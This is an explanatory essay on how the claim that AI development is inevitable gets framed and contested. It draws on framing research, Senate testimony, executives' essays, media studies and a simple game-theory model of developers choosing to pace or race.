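# Is AI development inevitable? How the claim is made, contested and tested on the public

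## What is a framing contest, and what does it mean to call AI inevitable?

The inevitability claim is that artificial intelligence (AI) will be developed, or will spread into daily life, whatever people decide. Company heads, officials and commentators make it in several forms, often by presenting AI as a race between companies or countries in which slowing down means losing. Campaigners, researchers and some politicians reply that people choose what AI to build, how fast, with whose money and under which laws, and that they can slow, redirect or refuse its development. Some want pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting development. Others want a pause (a temporary halt) or a prohibition (a legal ban on building some kind of AI until stated conditions are met).

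Part of this dispute is about facts, such as whether rivals would catch up with a country that held back. Another part is about how to describe the situation, and social scientists use the term "frame" to discuss arguments of that sort.

### Frames

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes, judgements and remedies stand out more than others. To give communication scholars one definition in place of many loose ones, Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined it by selection and salience, meaning that a communicator picks out some aspects of a situation and makes them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. A full frame defines a problem, names its cause, makes a moral judgement and suggests a remedy. Entman gives the example of the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated a civil war abroad as a problem, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic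 aggressors, and recommended American support for the other side.

Entman cited a well-known experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that wording matters. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that was expected to kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 percent chose the first. Kahneman and Tversky then described the same programmes by how many people would die. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain, and under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. With this wording, only 22 percent chose the first.

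That result is a special case because the two descriptions were logically equivalent. Most political framing draws people's attention to different considerations. Entman also cites AIDS surveys in which a majority supported patients' rights when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health. Nearly all arguments about AI are of this second kind. Someone who describes AI development as a race and someone who describes it as a series of choices are pointing to different facts, and both sets of facts could be true.

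What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Entman argues, American elites debated two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait: war now, or sanctions now with war likely later. Hardly anyone in authority argued for negotiation, so journalists did not treat it as news. As a result, it gained few supporters, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. The race frame for AI could work the same way. If the problem is that a rival may get there first, the obvious remedies are to speed up or to hinder the rival, and an agreement to go slower drops out of the debate without anyone having argued against it.

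### Contests between frames

Entman was mostly concerned with news, while sociologists used frames to study how protest movements persuade people to join. Benford and Snow (2000) reviewed that research in *Framing Processes and Social Movements* and divided a movement's work into three tasks. Activists have to say what is wrong and who is to blame (diagnostic framing), what should be done about it (prognostic framing), and why people should act (motivational framing).

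The diagnosis tends to narrow the remedies that sound reasonable, which is one reason movements quarrel over it. Peace groups of the 1980s disagreed bitterly about whether to blame the nuclear threat on runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, moral decline or one of the superpowers. They also had trouble with the third task. Benford found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the danger was, the less they believed they could do anything about it, and that they dealt with this by appealing to duty. An inevitability claim can undermine the same belief. A person can accept that AI is dangerous and that a pause would help, and still do nothing because a pause seems impossible.

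Benford and Snow use "counterframing" for attempts to rebut or neutralise another group's version of events. They credit the sociologist Charlotte Ryan with the phrase "framing contest" for the resulting struggle, in which each group tries to have its frame accepted as the natural way to see an issue. A counter-narrative is an account that people offer to displace a dominant one, which here is that nobody can stop AI. "The race is not real" is a counterframe, but it becomes a counter-narrative only when it comes with an account of what is happening instead and how it could go differently.

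Such contests also take place inside organisations. In *Framing Contests*, Kaplan (2008) observed day-to-day strategy-making in one firm, where managers had different frames for where the market was heading and which solutions would suit it. When these frames clashed, managers used political tactics to make their own predominate. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, Kaplan explained that these contests end when someone adjusts their frame to neutralise the opposition or win it over, and that the firm needs only enough agreement for a decision to go forward. This seems relevant to AI companies, whose staff and managers may disagree about whether slowing down is an option.

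It is much harder to explain why one side wins. The usual explanation is resonance, meaning how well a frame fits what an audience already believes. Benford and Snow divide this into credibility (whether the frame is consistent, seems to fit events and comes from someone people trust) and salience (whether it touches on things the audience cares about, has lived through or knows from its own culture's stories). Peace groups, for instance, sought credibility by recruiting former members of the defence establishment to speak at rallies. But Benford and Snow also complain that studies of framing contests often explain the outcome by saying that the winners had the most resonant frame, which is a tautology if the only sign of resonance is that they won. Similarly, saying that a message "resonated" doesn't explain a shift in opinion about AI unless there is evidence of resonance besides the shift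 itself.

### Nuclear power as a worked case

The classic study of a framing contest over technology is *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), by the sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani. They examined coverage from 1945 into the 1980s in television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns, and sorted it into "packages", each with a central frame and associated metaphors and catchphrases.

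For about two decades the progress package had the field largely to itself. It tied nuclear power to, in Gamson and Modigliani's words, "society's commitment to technological development and economic growth". The historian Del Pero (2015), in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*, describes how far this went. Officials spoke of the atom as a gift from God, Disney produced *Our Friend the Atom*, and even the radical students who wrote the Port Huron Statement of 1962 looked forward to small humane communities running on nuclear energy. Del Pero's point is that the talk of progress took nuclear power out of politics, since it made the technology's growth look like a straight line that nobody could sensibly contest. Business seemed to bear this out for a while. American utilities committed to buying 68 reactors between 1966 and 1968, against 22 in the whole decade before, and President Nixon predicted that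 nuclear plants would supply half of the country's electricity by 2000. (The real figure for that year was about a fifth.)

The rival "runaway" package presented nuclear power as a force that people had released and could no longer control. According to Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, journalists relied on this frame and a "public accountability" frame after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. *Time* ran a picture of the reactor under the headline "Nuclear Nightmare". The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened both frames.

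The order of events suggests that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was only part of what changed the frame. Fermi 1, a reactor near Detroit, had also partially melted down in 1966, but the press took little notice. Del Pero gives four reasons for the industry's trouble in the 1970s: the public had become more aware of ecological damage, trust in experts and politicians had collapsed, utilities had oversold the technology and misjudged demand for power, and regulation had become stricter. In 1970 voters in Eugene, Oregon, delayed a plant by four years, and in 1974 the moderate Sierra Club called for a nuclear moratorium. Gamson and Modigliani also found that public support was falling before Three Mile Island, and that it partly recovered after the burst of publicity passed. The accident mattered because critics already had a frame for interpreting it and organisations to promote that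 frame.

This history can't settle how much of the industry's decline was due to framing. Costs were high throughout. Critics changed people's minds, but they also succeeded through lawsuits, permits and new regulators, which made plants slower and more expensive to build.

The runaway frame was against nuclear power but also rather fatalistic, because it implied that the technology was already beyond control and that people could do little except worry. In the public accountability frame, the blame fell on companies and regulators, who could be made to behave differently. A frightening account of AI therefore doesn't necessarily counter the claim that AI is inevitable, and may even share its main premise.

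### When people hear both sides

Many framing experiments show people a single frame and measure its effect, but people usually hear competing frames on a contested issue. In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman proposed a theory to account for this competition. In their theory, a consideration affects someone's opinion only if the person already understands it, has it in mind at the time and, when motivated to think the matter over, judges it relevant and persuasive. Hearing an opposing argument tends to prompt people to make that judgment.

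They tested this with experiments on subjects such as limits to urban growth. They had separate participants rate the strength of various arguments, then varied which arguments people read, how often, and whether these came from one side or both. A strong frame moved opinion when it stood alone. Two strong frames from opposite sides left opinion about where it would have been without either. When people read a strong frame and an opposing weak one, opinion moved toward the strong frame, and the weak one sometimes backfired. Repeating a frame had less effect on opinion than the frame's strength did.

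Rating the arguments in advance partly avoids the circularity that Benford and Snow complained about, though it does not explain why people find an argument strong. For AI, the lesson is mostly to be cautious about studies that present only one side. If support for a pause rises after people are shown a case for it, the study has measured the argument's effect on people who have not just heard "but China won't stop". A study that tests only the race frame has the same limitation.

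### Determinism and "inevitabilism"

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society must adapt to it. The guidebook to the 1933 world's fair in Chicago summarized this view as "Science Finds, Industry Applies, Man Conforms." Several people have often arrived at the same invention independently at about the same time, which suggests that the state of knowledge matters more than any one inventor's decision. This supports the claim that technology develops by its own logic, but not the claim that society must adapt to it. Even if someone was bound to work out nuclear fission, it does not follow that Americans were bound to build any given number of reactors.

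In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), the scholar Shoshana Zuboff uses a different word, "inevitabilism", for the doctrine, common among technology companies, that a world full of connected, data-gathering devices is coming regardless, so resistance is pointless. She objects that this passes off particular firms' commercial decisions as the natural course of technology. Unlike determinism, a theory about history that a person with nothing to gain might hold, inevitabilism is a way of talking that benefits the people who use it. The charge is worth taking seriously, but it doesn't prove the claim false, because a company may profit from saying that AI is unstoppable and also be right.

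### Four claims in one word

Whether it is right depends on what "inevitable" means, and people use the word for at least four claims that need different evidence.

*Autonomous advance* is the claim that AI will advance whatever anyone does. It is the only one of the four claims that fully fits the word "inevitable". It is also the easiest to refute in principle, because it would be false if governments or companies deliberately held AI capabilities back for a substantial time and nobody else made up the difference. Past restraint on other valuable and feasible technologies would count less directly, as evidence against the general theory behind the claim. The claim needs a date, since no observation can refute "sooner or later". It also differs from a forecast that people will choose to carry on, which may well be correct but still leaves them able to choose otherwise.

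*Unilateral futility* is the far more modest claim that no single company or country can stop AI. It could be true even if all the leading developers could stop together. Suppose that each of two countries would rather continue whatever the other does, but both would prefer a joint halt to a race. Neither can fix this alone, but an enforceable agreement would. So unilateral futility is as much an argument for a treaty as against restraint. Evidence against it could include an actor that controls something the others cannot replace, such as a critical step in making advanced chips, or cases in which one leader slowed down and its rivals slowed too. Evidence that one country could delay the others by two years would not refute the literal claim, but would make it matter much less in practice.

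The claim of *prohibitive cost* is that stopping is possible but would sacrifice too much through lost medicines, lost growth, intrusive enforcement or military weakness. No single observation can settle this, because it depends on values as well as on a comparison of outcomes. Evidence could undermine it by showing that enforcement would be less burdensome than its proponents assume, that the benefits would arrive nearly as soon under a slower schedule, or that the expected harm of continuing is larger than the expected harm of stopping. The answer may also differ by remedy, since slowing development would sacrifice less than prohibiting it. Prohibitive cost contradicts autonomous advance, because someone who says stopping would be ruinous is arguing about whether it is wise, which assumes that it is possible.

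*Forced adoption* is the claim that people must use AI in their work, schools and private lives or be left behind. It concerns users and is largely independent of AI development, since existing systems could keep spreading even if development halted tomorrow, and whole professions could decline to use new systems even if it sped up. Evidence against the claim would be workers, firms or schools that refuse AI and do no worse for it, or rules that succeed in keeping AI out of some activity. Where refusal does carry a penalty, it matters who imposes it. An employer who dismisses staff for not using a chatbot has made their adoption compulsory, but could have decided otherwise.

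## How do companies, officials and journalists present AI as an unstoppable race?

Speakers seldom say which of these four claims they mean, so listeners usually have to infer it from a metaphor. In 2023, William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a Senate hearing that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle." Cory Booker, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, had said at a hearing earlier that year that there was no way to put the genie back, and that AI was "exploding" around the world.

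### Genies and gold rushes in the Senate

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the six hearings on AI oversight that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. The hearings lasted 15 hours and included 21 witnesses from AI companies, universities, the media and government. Leach, working alone, marked passages of up to six lines and grouped them into themes. Industry witnesses kept returning to three themes, which senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, AI is inevitable, and American AI carries American values. Leach illustrates each theme with examples but gives no counts, so the analysis can't show how common each theme was. Leach also reports that ten of sixteen participants came from industry, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 21 witnesses.

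Dally backed up his remark by pointing out that researchers publish AI algorithms widely and that anyone can easily send software across the world. That is a good argument about existing software, since nobody can withdraw a published algorithm, but a weaker one about future systems. The most capable models need huge numbers of specialised chips, which are much harder to copy than code, and Dally's employer is the leading seller of them. Because a genie is either in the bottle or out, the metaphor blurs the difference between keeping existing systems and building more.

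Leach also counts Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among those who treated AI as inevitable, but this classification is easier to dispute. Altman told senators that his company could give institutions time "to come to grips with this technology", or it could build something very powerful in secret and release it all at once. Leach calls this a false choice because it leaves out not building the system, but concedes that Altman never says outright that AI is inevitable. Altman was explaining why OpenAI releases its systems gradually, which doesn't imply that nobody could stop their development, so another coder could reasonably have classified the passage differently.

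Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, came closer to the point. Of the experts who wanted to pause AI development, he said "I don't think it's going to happen," and he compared the situation to a gold rush with very few law enforcers around. Leach treats this as a belief in inevitability too. Strictly speaking it is a forecast about what people will choose, and a gold rush is an odd picture of an unstoppable force, since governments can send marshals. (Blumenthal was holding the hearings to work out what the law should be.)

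Even so, the senator's forecast had some of the effect that calling a pause impossible would have had. Two of the witnesses, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed an open letter in 2023 calling for a pause of at least six months. The senator was well placed to take up their idea, but he set it aside because he expected it to fail. Negotiation with Iraq dropped out of the debate before the Gulf War in much the same way.

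People outside the industry also talked this way. Russell, who wanted the pause, put the cash value of human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more and called it "a huge magnet in the future pulling us forward". For *AI as "Unstoppable" and Other Inevitability Narratives in Tech*, Tacheva, Appedu and Wright (2024) drew on more than 1,200 company statements, policy briefs, media stories and other items. They write that both supporters and critics describe AI as unstoppable, but they report no counts or coding scheme, so it is unclear how often either group does so. They also write that the word often comes with the argument that if we don't build AI, an enemy country will.

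That argument may also explain a contradiction that Leach noticed. Industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also so delicate that heavy regulation would stall it. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked for "precision regulation" of particular uses rather than of the technology itself, and Altman asked senators not to stop smaller companies and researchers from innovating. A law can't stall something that will advance whatever anyone does, so the two claims are consistent only if AI will advance somewhere in the world regardless, while the United States could easily lose its lead to a rival. Dally talked about "preserving the U.S. lead", and Senator Chris Coons worried that China was building AI to reinforce the values of its Communist Party.

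### One passage taken apart

Company heads have more control over their wording in essays than when answering senators' questions, so scholars of rhetoric have studied the essays to see the technique more clearly. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) closely analyses two from the autumn of 2024: Altman's *The Intelligence Age*, about a thousand words long, and *Machines of Loving Grace*, about ten times longer, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Both concern what AI companies often call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

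Barkett found the same four moves in both. The writer denies being a prophet but predicts the future anyway. He presents AGI as the next step in human history. He admits to risks without changing his forecast. He makes his company seem necessary without ever describing it as a business. Amodei wrote that AI companies that dwell on the benefits "can come off like propagandists", but he spent most of the essay on the benefits.

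Two of Altman's sentences show the second move. He wrote that "Technology brought us" out of the Stone Age, first into the Agricultural Age and later into the Industrial Age, and that now "the path to the Intelligence Age is paved with compute, energy, and human will."

The first sentence presents history as a fixed sequence. It lists three ages in order, then a fourth that already has a capitalized name, as though it had been due before anyone built it. Technology is the subject of the sentence and "us" is the object, which makes people seem passive. The sentence leaves out the laws, strikes and wars that settled who gained from industrial machinery.

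The second sentence uses a passive verb, "is paved", and names the paving materials but not who lays them. That work falls to Altman's company, its competitors, their investors and the utilities that supply their electricity. Barkett observes that a path implies the destination existed before the traveller set out. In this metaphor, people can choose how fast they travel but not where they are going.

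However, the third thing Altman lists is "human will", and if AI needs people to will it, they could also stop. Read literally, his sentence contradicts the claim that AI will advance whatever anyone does. He could have written that OpenAI and its rivals intend to build more capable systems and need chips, electricity and determination to do it. That version would list the same requirements, but a reader would be much more likely to ask whether the companies should build these systems.

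Searching only for passive verbs would miss some of the phrases that leave out the people behind AI. Barkett gives "deep learning worked", another phrase from Altman's essay, as an example of a passive construction. The phrase is active, as is "technology brought us", but it does leave out the people who made deep learning work and the money they spent, which is Barkett's main point.

Metaphors from nature are another common way to leave people out. A speaker in the European Parliament said, "As the steady stream of AI progress surges forward, it erodes traditional boundaries." The speaker went on to ask for an emergency plan and new protective infrastructure, but the metaphor still makes AI progress sound like a flood, which nobody causes or can negotiate with. Stone (2024), who quotes the passage in *International AI Narratives Research*, suggests saying instead that the dam may break if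 governments don't shore up their policies. This keeps the water metaphor but makes governments responsible for the dam.

In January 2026, Amodei explicitly used the language of inevitability in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay mostly about AI's dangers. He described humanity as entering a rite of passage that was "turbulent and inevitable". The metaphor of adolescence presents this as a stage that happens to people, who can only come through it well or badly. Eight months later, the heads of leading AI companies changed their language and spoke in favour of slowing down.

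### Where two readers of one essay disagree

Analysts mostly have to infer claims of inevitability from looser language, and they don't always infer the same thing. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) uses a more systematic method than Barkett's. Pérez-Urbina listed 19 people with great power over AI, mostly chief executives and investors, and selected 14 texts from 2017 to 2025 by the seven who had written most about its effects on society. He then labelled individual sentences for features such as visions of a near-utopian future, treating technology as the main or inevitable source of progress, and ways of answering or dismissing concerns. He scored each text by adding up the labels that expressed excessive faith in technology and subtracting those that challenged it, counting some labels double and adjusting for length.

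Ten of the 14 executives' texts combined the utopian future with technology as the engine of progress. The engine-of-progress label covers sentences that call technology essential, the primary cause of progress or inevitable. A person could easily believe the first two without the third, so the count doesn't show that ten texts call AI inevitable. Pérez-Urbina also chose the weights himself and reports no second coder to check his labels. He openly describes the paper as a work of opposition to the doctrine it studies.

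Both studies discuss Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*. Barkett treats it as an example of presenting AGI as inevitable, relying on a passage near the end about human moral intuitions leading towards democracy and the rule of law. Amodei wrote that humanity was already going that way, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and that AI could get it there sooner. His hedge is about the spread of democracy, not the arrival of AI. Pérez-Urbina puts the essay in a milder category, "benign techno-optimism", partly because such writing challenges the idea that technology inevitably drives progress.

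Barkett and Pérez-Urbina may both be right, because Barkett asks whether an essay assumes that AGI will arrive, and Pérez-Urbina asks whether it assumes that good results will follow on their own. Someone can be sure that powerful AI is coming and also think that people will have to work hard to make it turn out well. This seems to describe Amodei's published views fairly, along with a good deal of writing by people who worry about AI. So a text can be scored as "anti-inevitability" in one study even if it takes the development of AI entirely for granted.

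The studies also differ on how much company heads have in common. Barkett thinks Altman's and Amodei's essays are alike more because of their companies' positions than the men's personalities, but allows that imitation and market pressure may partly explain the likeness. Two essays in the same genre, published within weeks of each other, are weak evidence for that view. Pérez-Urbina's larger set is more varied. It ranges from the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, which acknowledges no concerns about AI, to Amodei's 2023 remarks on his company's safety policy and an article by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, calling for laws and political mechanisms to keep AI under society's control.

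Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Sundar Pichai of Google wrote in 2020 about why AI needed regulation, and in 2025 about a golden age of innovation. This pattern is suggestive at best, as Pérez-Urbina acknowledges, because there are only two texts per person, often written for different audiences.

### Journeys, races, wars and buildings

Essays by company heads are a small part of what people hear. Stone, a researcher at Cambridge, collected about 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US, much of it from committee meetings, where companies, officials, academics and campaigners all speak to the same legislators. He used social media comments on those proceedings to represent the public. He sorted the metaphors using a typology of 22 "narrative frames", and four of these frames accounted for nearly all the metaphors.

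| Frame | Example | Who favoured it | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journey-race | "in the sprint for market dominance" | Industry | There is a prize, and the race is already on |
| Journey | "We're on a journey at the moment" | Civil servants | Movement is progress, though nobody says where to |
| War | "on the front lines of AI ethics" | Campaigners, academics, legislators and the public | There is an enemy, and something precious to defend |
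| Building | "laying the groundwork for success" | Heads of government and other political leaders | Somebody has a plan, and people carry it out together |

Describing AI development as a race makes it seem more inevitable than any other framing does. Amodei, testifying to the Judiciary Committee, asked for testing "at regular checkpoints" and said that "progress is driven by others who are not likely to slow down anytime soon". His wording makes everyone but himself responsible for that progress. As Stone observes of the checkpoints, a race has rules, so someone who talks this way can sincerely support regulation. But the public is cast as a supportive audience, and the rules are there to make the contest fair and the winner legitimate. They are not about whether the race should be held.

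Civil servants' talk of journeys sounds harmless by comparison, which Stone thinks is the problem with it. An official who says "we're on the path" and an executive who says "we're leading the pack" seem to a legislator to agree, but only the executive has said what the goal is. Building is the least fatalistic of the four metaphors, because a building needs a blueprint and its owners can renovate it. Political leaders used it often, so officials in this period did not always describe AI as a race.

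Stone argues that campaigners unintentionally help the industry by using the language of war, which requires an enemy. Most people distrust technology companies but don't see them as evil enough to be that enemy, and software doesn't fit the role either, so in Stone's account people eventually settle on a hostile foreign state. They then want their own side to win, which is what the industry argues for.

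This is plausible, but it is a conjecture. Stone doesn't report how often the frames appear, and he didn't test how hearing them changed anyone's views. As evidence that metaphors matter, he cites an experiment in which about 500 people read the same crime statistics. When crime was described as a beast, readers leaned towards police and prisons, and when it was described as a virus, they leaned towards education and jobs. But the experiment was about crime, and nobody in it argued against the metaphors. Stone also infers from the industry's consistent language that it chooses its words deliberately. That may well be true, but people who work in the same business and attend the same conferences tend to sound alike anyway.

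### The race with China in Washington

Appeals to a foreign rival have become more prominent since Stone's sample ended in 2024, and politicians from both parties have made them. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden warned that AI could "spawn new threats" without safeguards, and also insisted that America, not China, must lead its development. A House Republican had already said that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence." *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes both remarks. It also quotes a Senate hearing on AI competitiveness in May 2025, where Ted Cruz, a Republican, said that "America has to beat China in the AI race" and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, said "we want to win against China". Altman, testifying again two years after his first appearance, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

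Biden had mentioned the safeguards and the race together, as two things the country needed, whereas in Altman's phrase, whether regulation is acceptable depends on the race. The Trump administration went further, replacing Biden's executive order on AI safety in January 2025 with one about removing barriers to American leadership. According to Pérez-Urbina, Vice President Vance told an international AI summit in Paris the next month that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. Trump has summarized the argument as "whoever wins AI wins".

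Trump treats it as settled that everyone is racing and will keep racing, but not that America will win. The outcome of a race is open, so in one way a race is the opposite of an inevitability, and the warning that America might lose is meant to make people act. Trump also leaves out what the prize is and how anyone would know that the race was over. A race to build a particular weapon ends when someone builds it, but "winning AI" could mean having the best model, the most customers, the strongest army or the first superintelligence, and these would call for different policies.

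*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that framing AI as an arms race has led the United States to give up its own rules on AI. The timing is consistent with this, but an administration that disliked regulation for other reasons might have dropped the same rules and cited China as the reason.

### What the newspapers printed

Politicians and executives need journalists to carry their language to everyone else. Researchers have given three quite different answers to the question of how much of it reaches the public.

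The largest and oldest count is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles from American news sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They used keywords to look for four frames in these articles. For the competition frame, a word such as "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "arms race" had to appear within 20 characters of a mention of AI.

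Competition came up 1,702 times, a world without work 688 times, an economic gold rush 670 times and killer robots 480 times. In 2020, competition came up about as often as the other three combined. But only 3,207 articles, or 2.6 percent of those that mentioned AI, used any of the four. Much of the rest was ordinary business news.

A window of 20 characters is only a few words wide, so the search would miss a long article about a technological cold war if its terms were far apart. It would also count an article about two companies battling for engineers, which has nothing to do with China. PR Newswire, which distributes press releases, was the source that used the competition frame most. Together with two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it accounts for about 30 percent of the total, so a good part of the "media" race frame in those years came from companies writing about themselves.

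João Magalhães of the University of Manchester and Rik Smit of the University of Groningen studied coverage of AI in *The New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and Brazil's *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023, a period that includes ChatGPT's launch. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found that the papers hyped AI less than critics of the press had assumed. Reporters covered struggles over AI among governments, companies, experts and citizens. But all three papers presented AI's impact as unavoidable and its course as still uncertain, which Magalhães and Smit call "open-ended technological inevitability". The papers also all compared AI to nuclear weapons or to climate change.

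Magalhães says that journalists who presented AI as inevitable ended up serving the big technology companies, and that they should have given more space to people calling for radical resistance. One can accept his finding about the coverage without accepting this criticism. The label "inevitability" covers both the claim that AI would affect schools and the claim that nobody could halt the development of more powerful systems. The first is much easier to defend, because a great many students and office workers were already using chatbots by September 2023.

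The third study also suggests that the press is not always compliant. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, using 8,924 articles about AI from January 2022 to September 2024 and another 4,000 on other subjects. It used two language models to identify the moral of each story and reduce it to a few keywords. People who checked a sample found most of the keywords relevant, though the two models often chose different ones. North American stories about AI leaned towards scepticism, risk, exploitation and greed, while stories from the other regions focused more on progress, prosperity and cooperation.

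North American journalists write negatively about many subjects, not especially about AI. Piper and Pearman estimate that a North American article about AI had a 33 percent chance of being negative in tone, compared with 41 percent for an article about something else. The region's articles were about 15 percentage points more likely than those from elsewhere to carry a cautionary moral, but the gap shrank to 5 points once the researchers accounted for tone.

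The American press was cautious about AI, and according to Magalhães and Smit, its leading newspaper also treated AI's impact as unavoidable. A story with the moral "Brace yourselves" does both, because it warns readers about AI while assuming that it is coming. Piper and Pearman didn't look for inevitability, so we can't tell from their results how many of the cautious stories made this assumption and how many suggested that someone might refuse AI.

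### "But there is a race"

The people in these studies could reply that they are describing what they see. Several companies are competing to build the most capable AI. Investors put more than $100 billion into the field in 2024, and early in 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that startled its American rivals. When Amodei told senators that others were unlikely to slow down, he was making a prediction about his competitors that held for the next two years. Labeling such a sentence a rhetorical device does not show that it is false. Barkett and Pérez-Urbina both say that they studied how people write about AI, not how the writing affects readers, and neither set out to check whether the forecasts were right.

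Officials' talk of China appears to be sincere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an account of background conversations with Biden's senior officials, who were apparently blunter about China in private than in public. According to the account, every conversation came back to China.

Officials can sincerely believe they are in a race and still be wrong about their rival. A critic quoted in the same work argues that the story of a race for global dominance began as a fiction, that almost nobody outside the West tells the stronger versions of it, and that many of its promoters stand to gain from investment or looser rules. On this view, the real race to AGI is mainly among American companies. If so, the main competitors fall under one government's jurisdiction, which matters a good deal for policy.

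The reply also supports the word "race" better than "unstoppable". People can observe competition, but the claim that it can't be stopped needs a further argument about what governments and companies could do together, and few of the speakers quoted here supply one. The description is also awkward because the speakers help to make it true. Amodei could point to others who would not slow down, but Altman or Pichai could count him among them.

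## How strong is the case that AI development cannot be stopped?

The core of the case that nobody can stop AI is that no developer can stop alone when each cites the others as a reason to continue. Company heads have other reasons too. In November 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable".

### The case in its holders' terms

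Amodei gave three reasons in the same sentence: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Most of this supports "undesirable". Only the remark about authoritarian states bears on "infeasible", because it implies that someone else would carry on. So Amodei is combining unilateral futility with prohibitive cost. He clearly doesn't believe that AI will advance the same way whatever anyone does, since he asks in the essay for a law to slow it down. The law he outlines would require companies to assess risks, submit to audits and give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and would pace the most advanced systems.

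Commercial rivalry is the most familiar obstacle. A company that spends extra months on testing gives its competitors those months to win customers and raise money for the next model. Amodei calls this race to the bottom "very real", though he thinks a leading company can partly reverse it. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, which then tend to take an interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for whoever is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Hsiao (2026) reported in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that the companies wanted a coordinated slowdown but said they could not arrange one alone. That explains why no company stops, but not why Congress couldn't stop all the American ones at once, as it can with drug makers.

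Rivalry between states is harder to deal with because no government stands above them. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Altman and Amodei both say a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. If losing would mean permanent domination, even a small chance that the other side was cheating on an agreement to stop could seem reason enough to continue.

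Know-how also spreads, so restricting a rival's equipment may not stop its progress. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a weaker chip that Nvidia made to comply with earlier rules, as *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) recounts. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors. This is good evidence that one country can't easily stop another that wants to continue, but weaker evidence about what two countries could do if both wanted to stop.

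Amodei trained as a biologist, hoping to find better treatments for diseases that had affected his family, and he thinks AI will speed up that work. If a halt delays a cure by a year, people will die in that year whom the cure might have saved. But the harm depends on how long a halt lasts and what it covers. During a six-month halt to training, scientists and doctors could keep using the models they already had.

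The remaining issue is verification, which would require inspectors to know where the chips were and what people were doing with them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how inspectors might check that known chips were running existing models rather than training new ones, but says this could not rule out research in secret data centres. Amodei himself has conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China may not be achievable, according to *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026).

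### Two developers

A small example shows why these obstacles matter and what could remove them. Two developers must each decide whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The made-up numbers show how good each result is for the developer choosing between the rows.

| | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

If one developer paces, the other gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If one races, the other gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both paced. Promises don't help, because a developer who fully trusted the other to pace would still gain by racing. An agreement would need a penalty that cuts the payoff for racing alone from 4 to below 3.

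Suppose that racing is also dangerous for the racer, perhaps because a developer in a hurry is likely to lose control of its own system, and that this cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 but leaves the other payoffs unchanged. If *p* is the probability that the other developer paces, pacing gives on average 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Racing gives 2 whatever the other developer does, so pacing is better whenever *p* is more than 50 percent.

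The outcome now depends on what each developer expects the other to do. Both will pace if each thinks the other is 60 percent likely to pace, but at 40 percent both will race, even though their technology and goals are the same as before. A treaty might also need only inspections to reassure each side, without penalties, because nobody wants to race against someone who is pacing.

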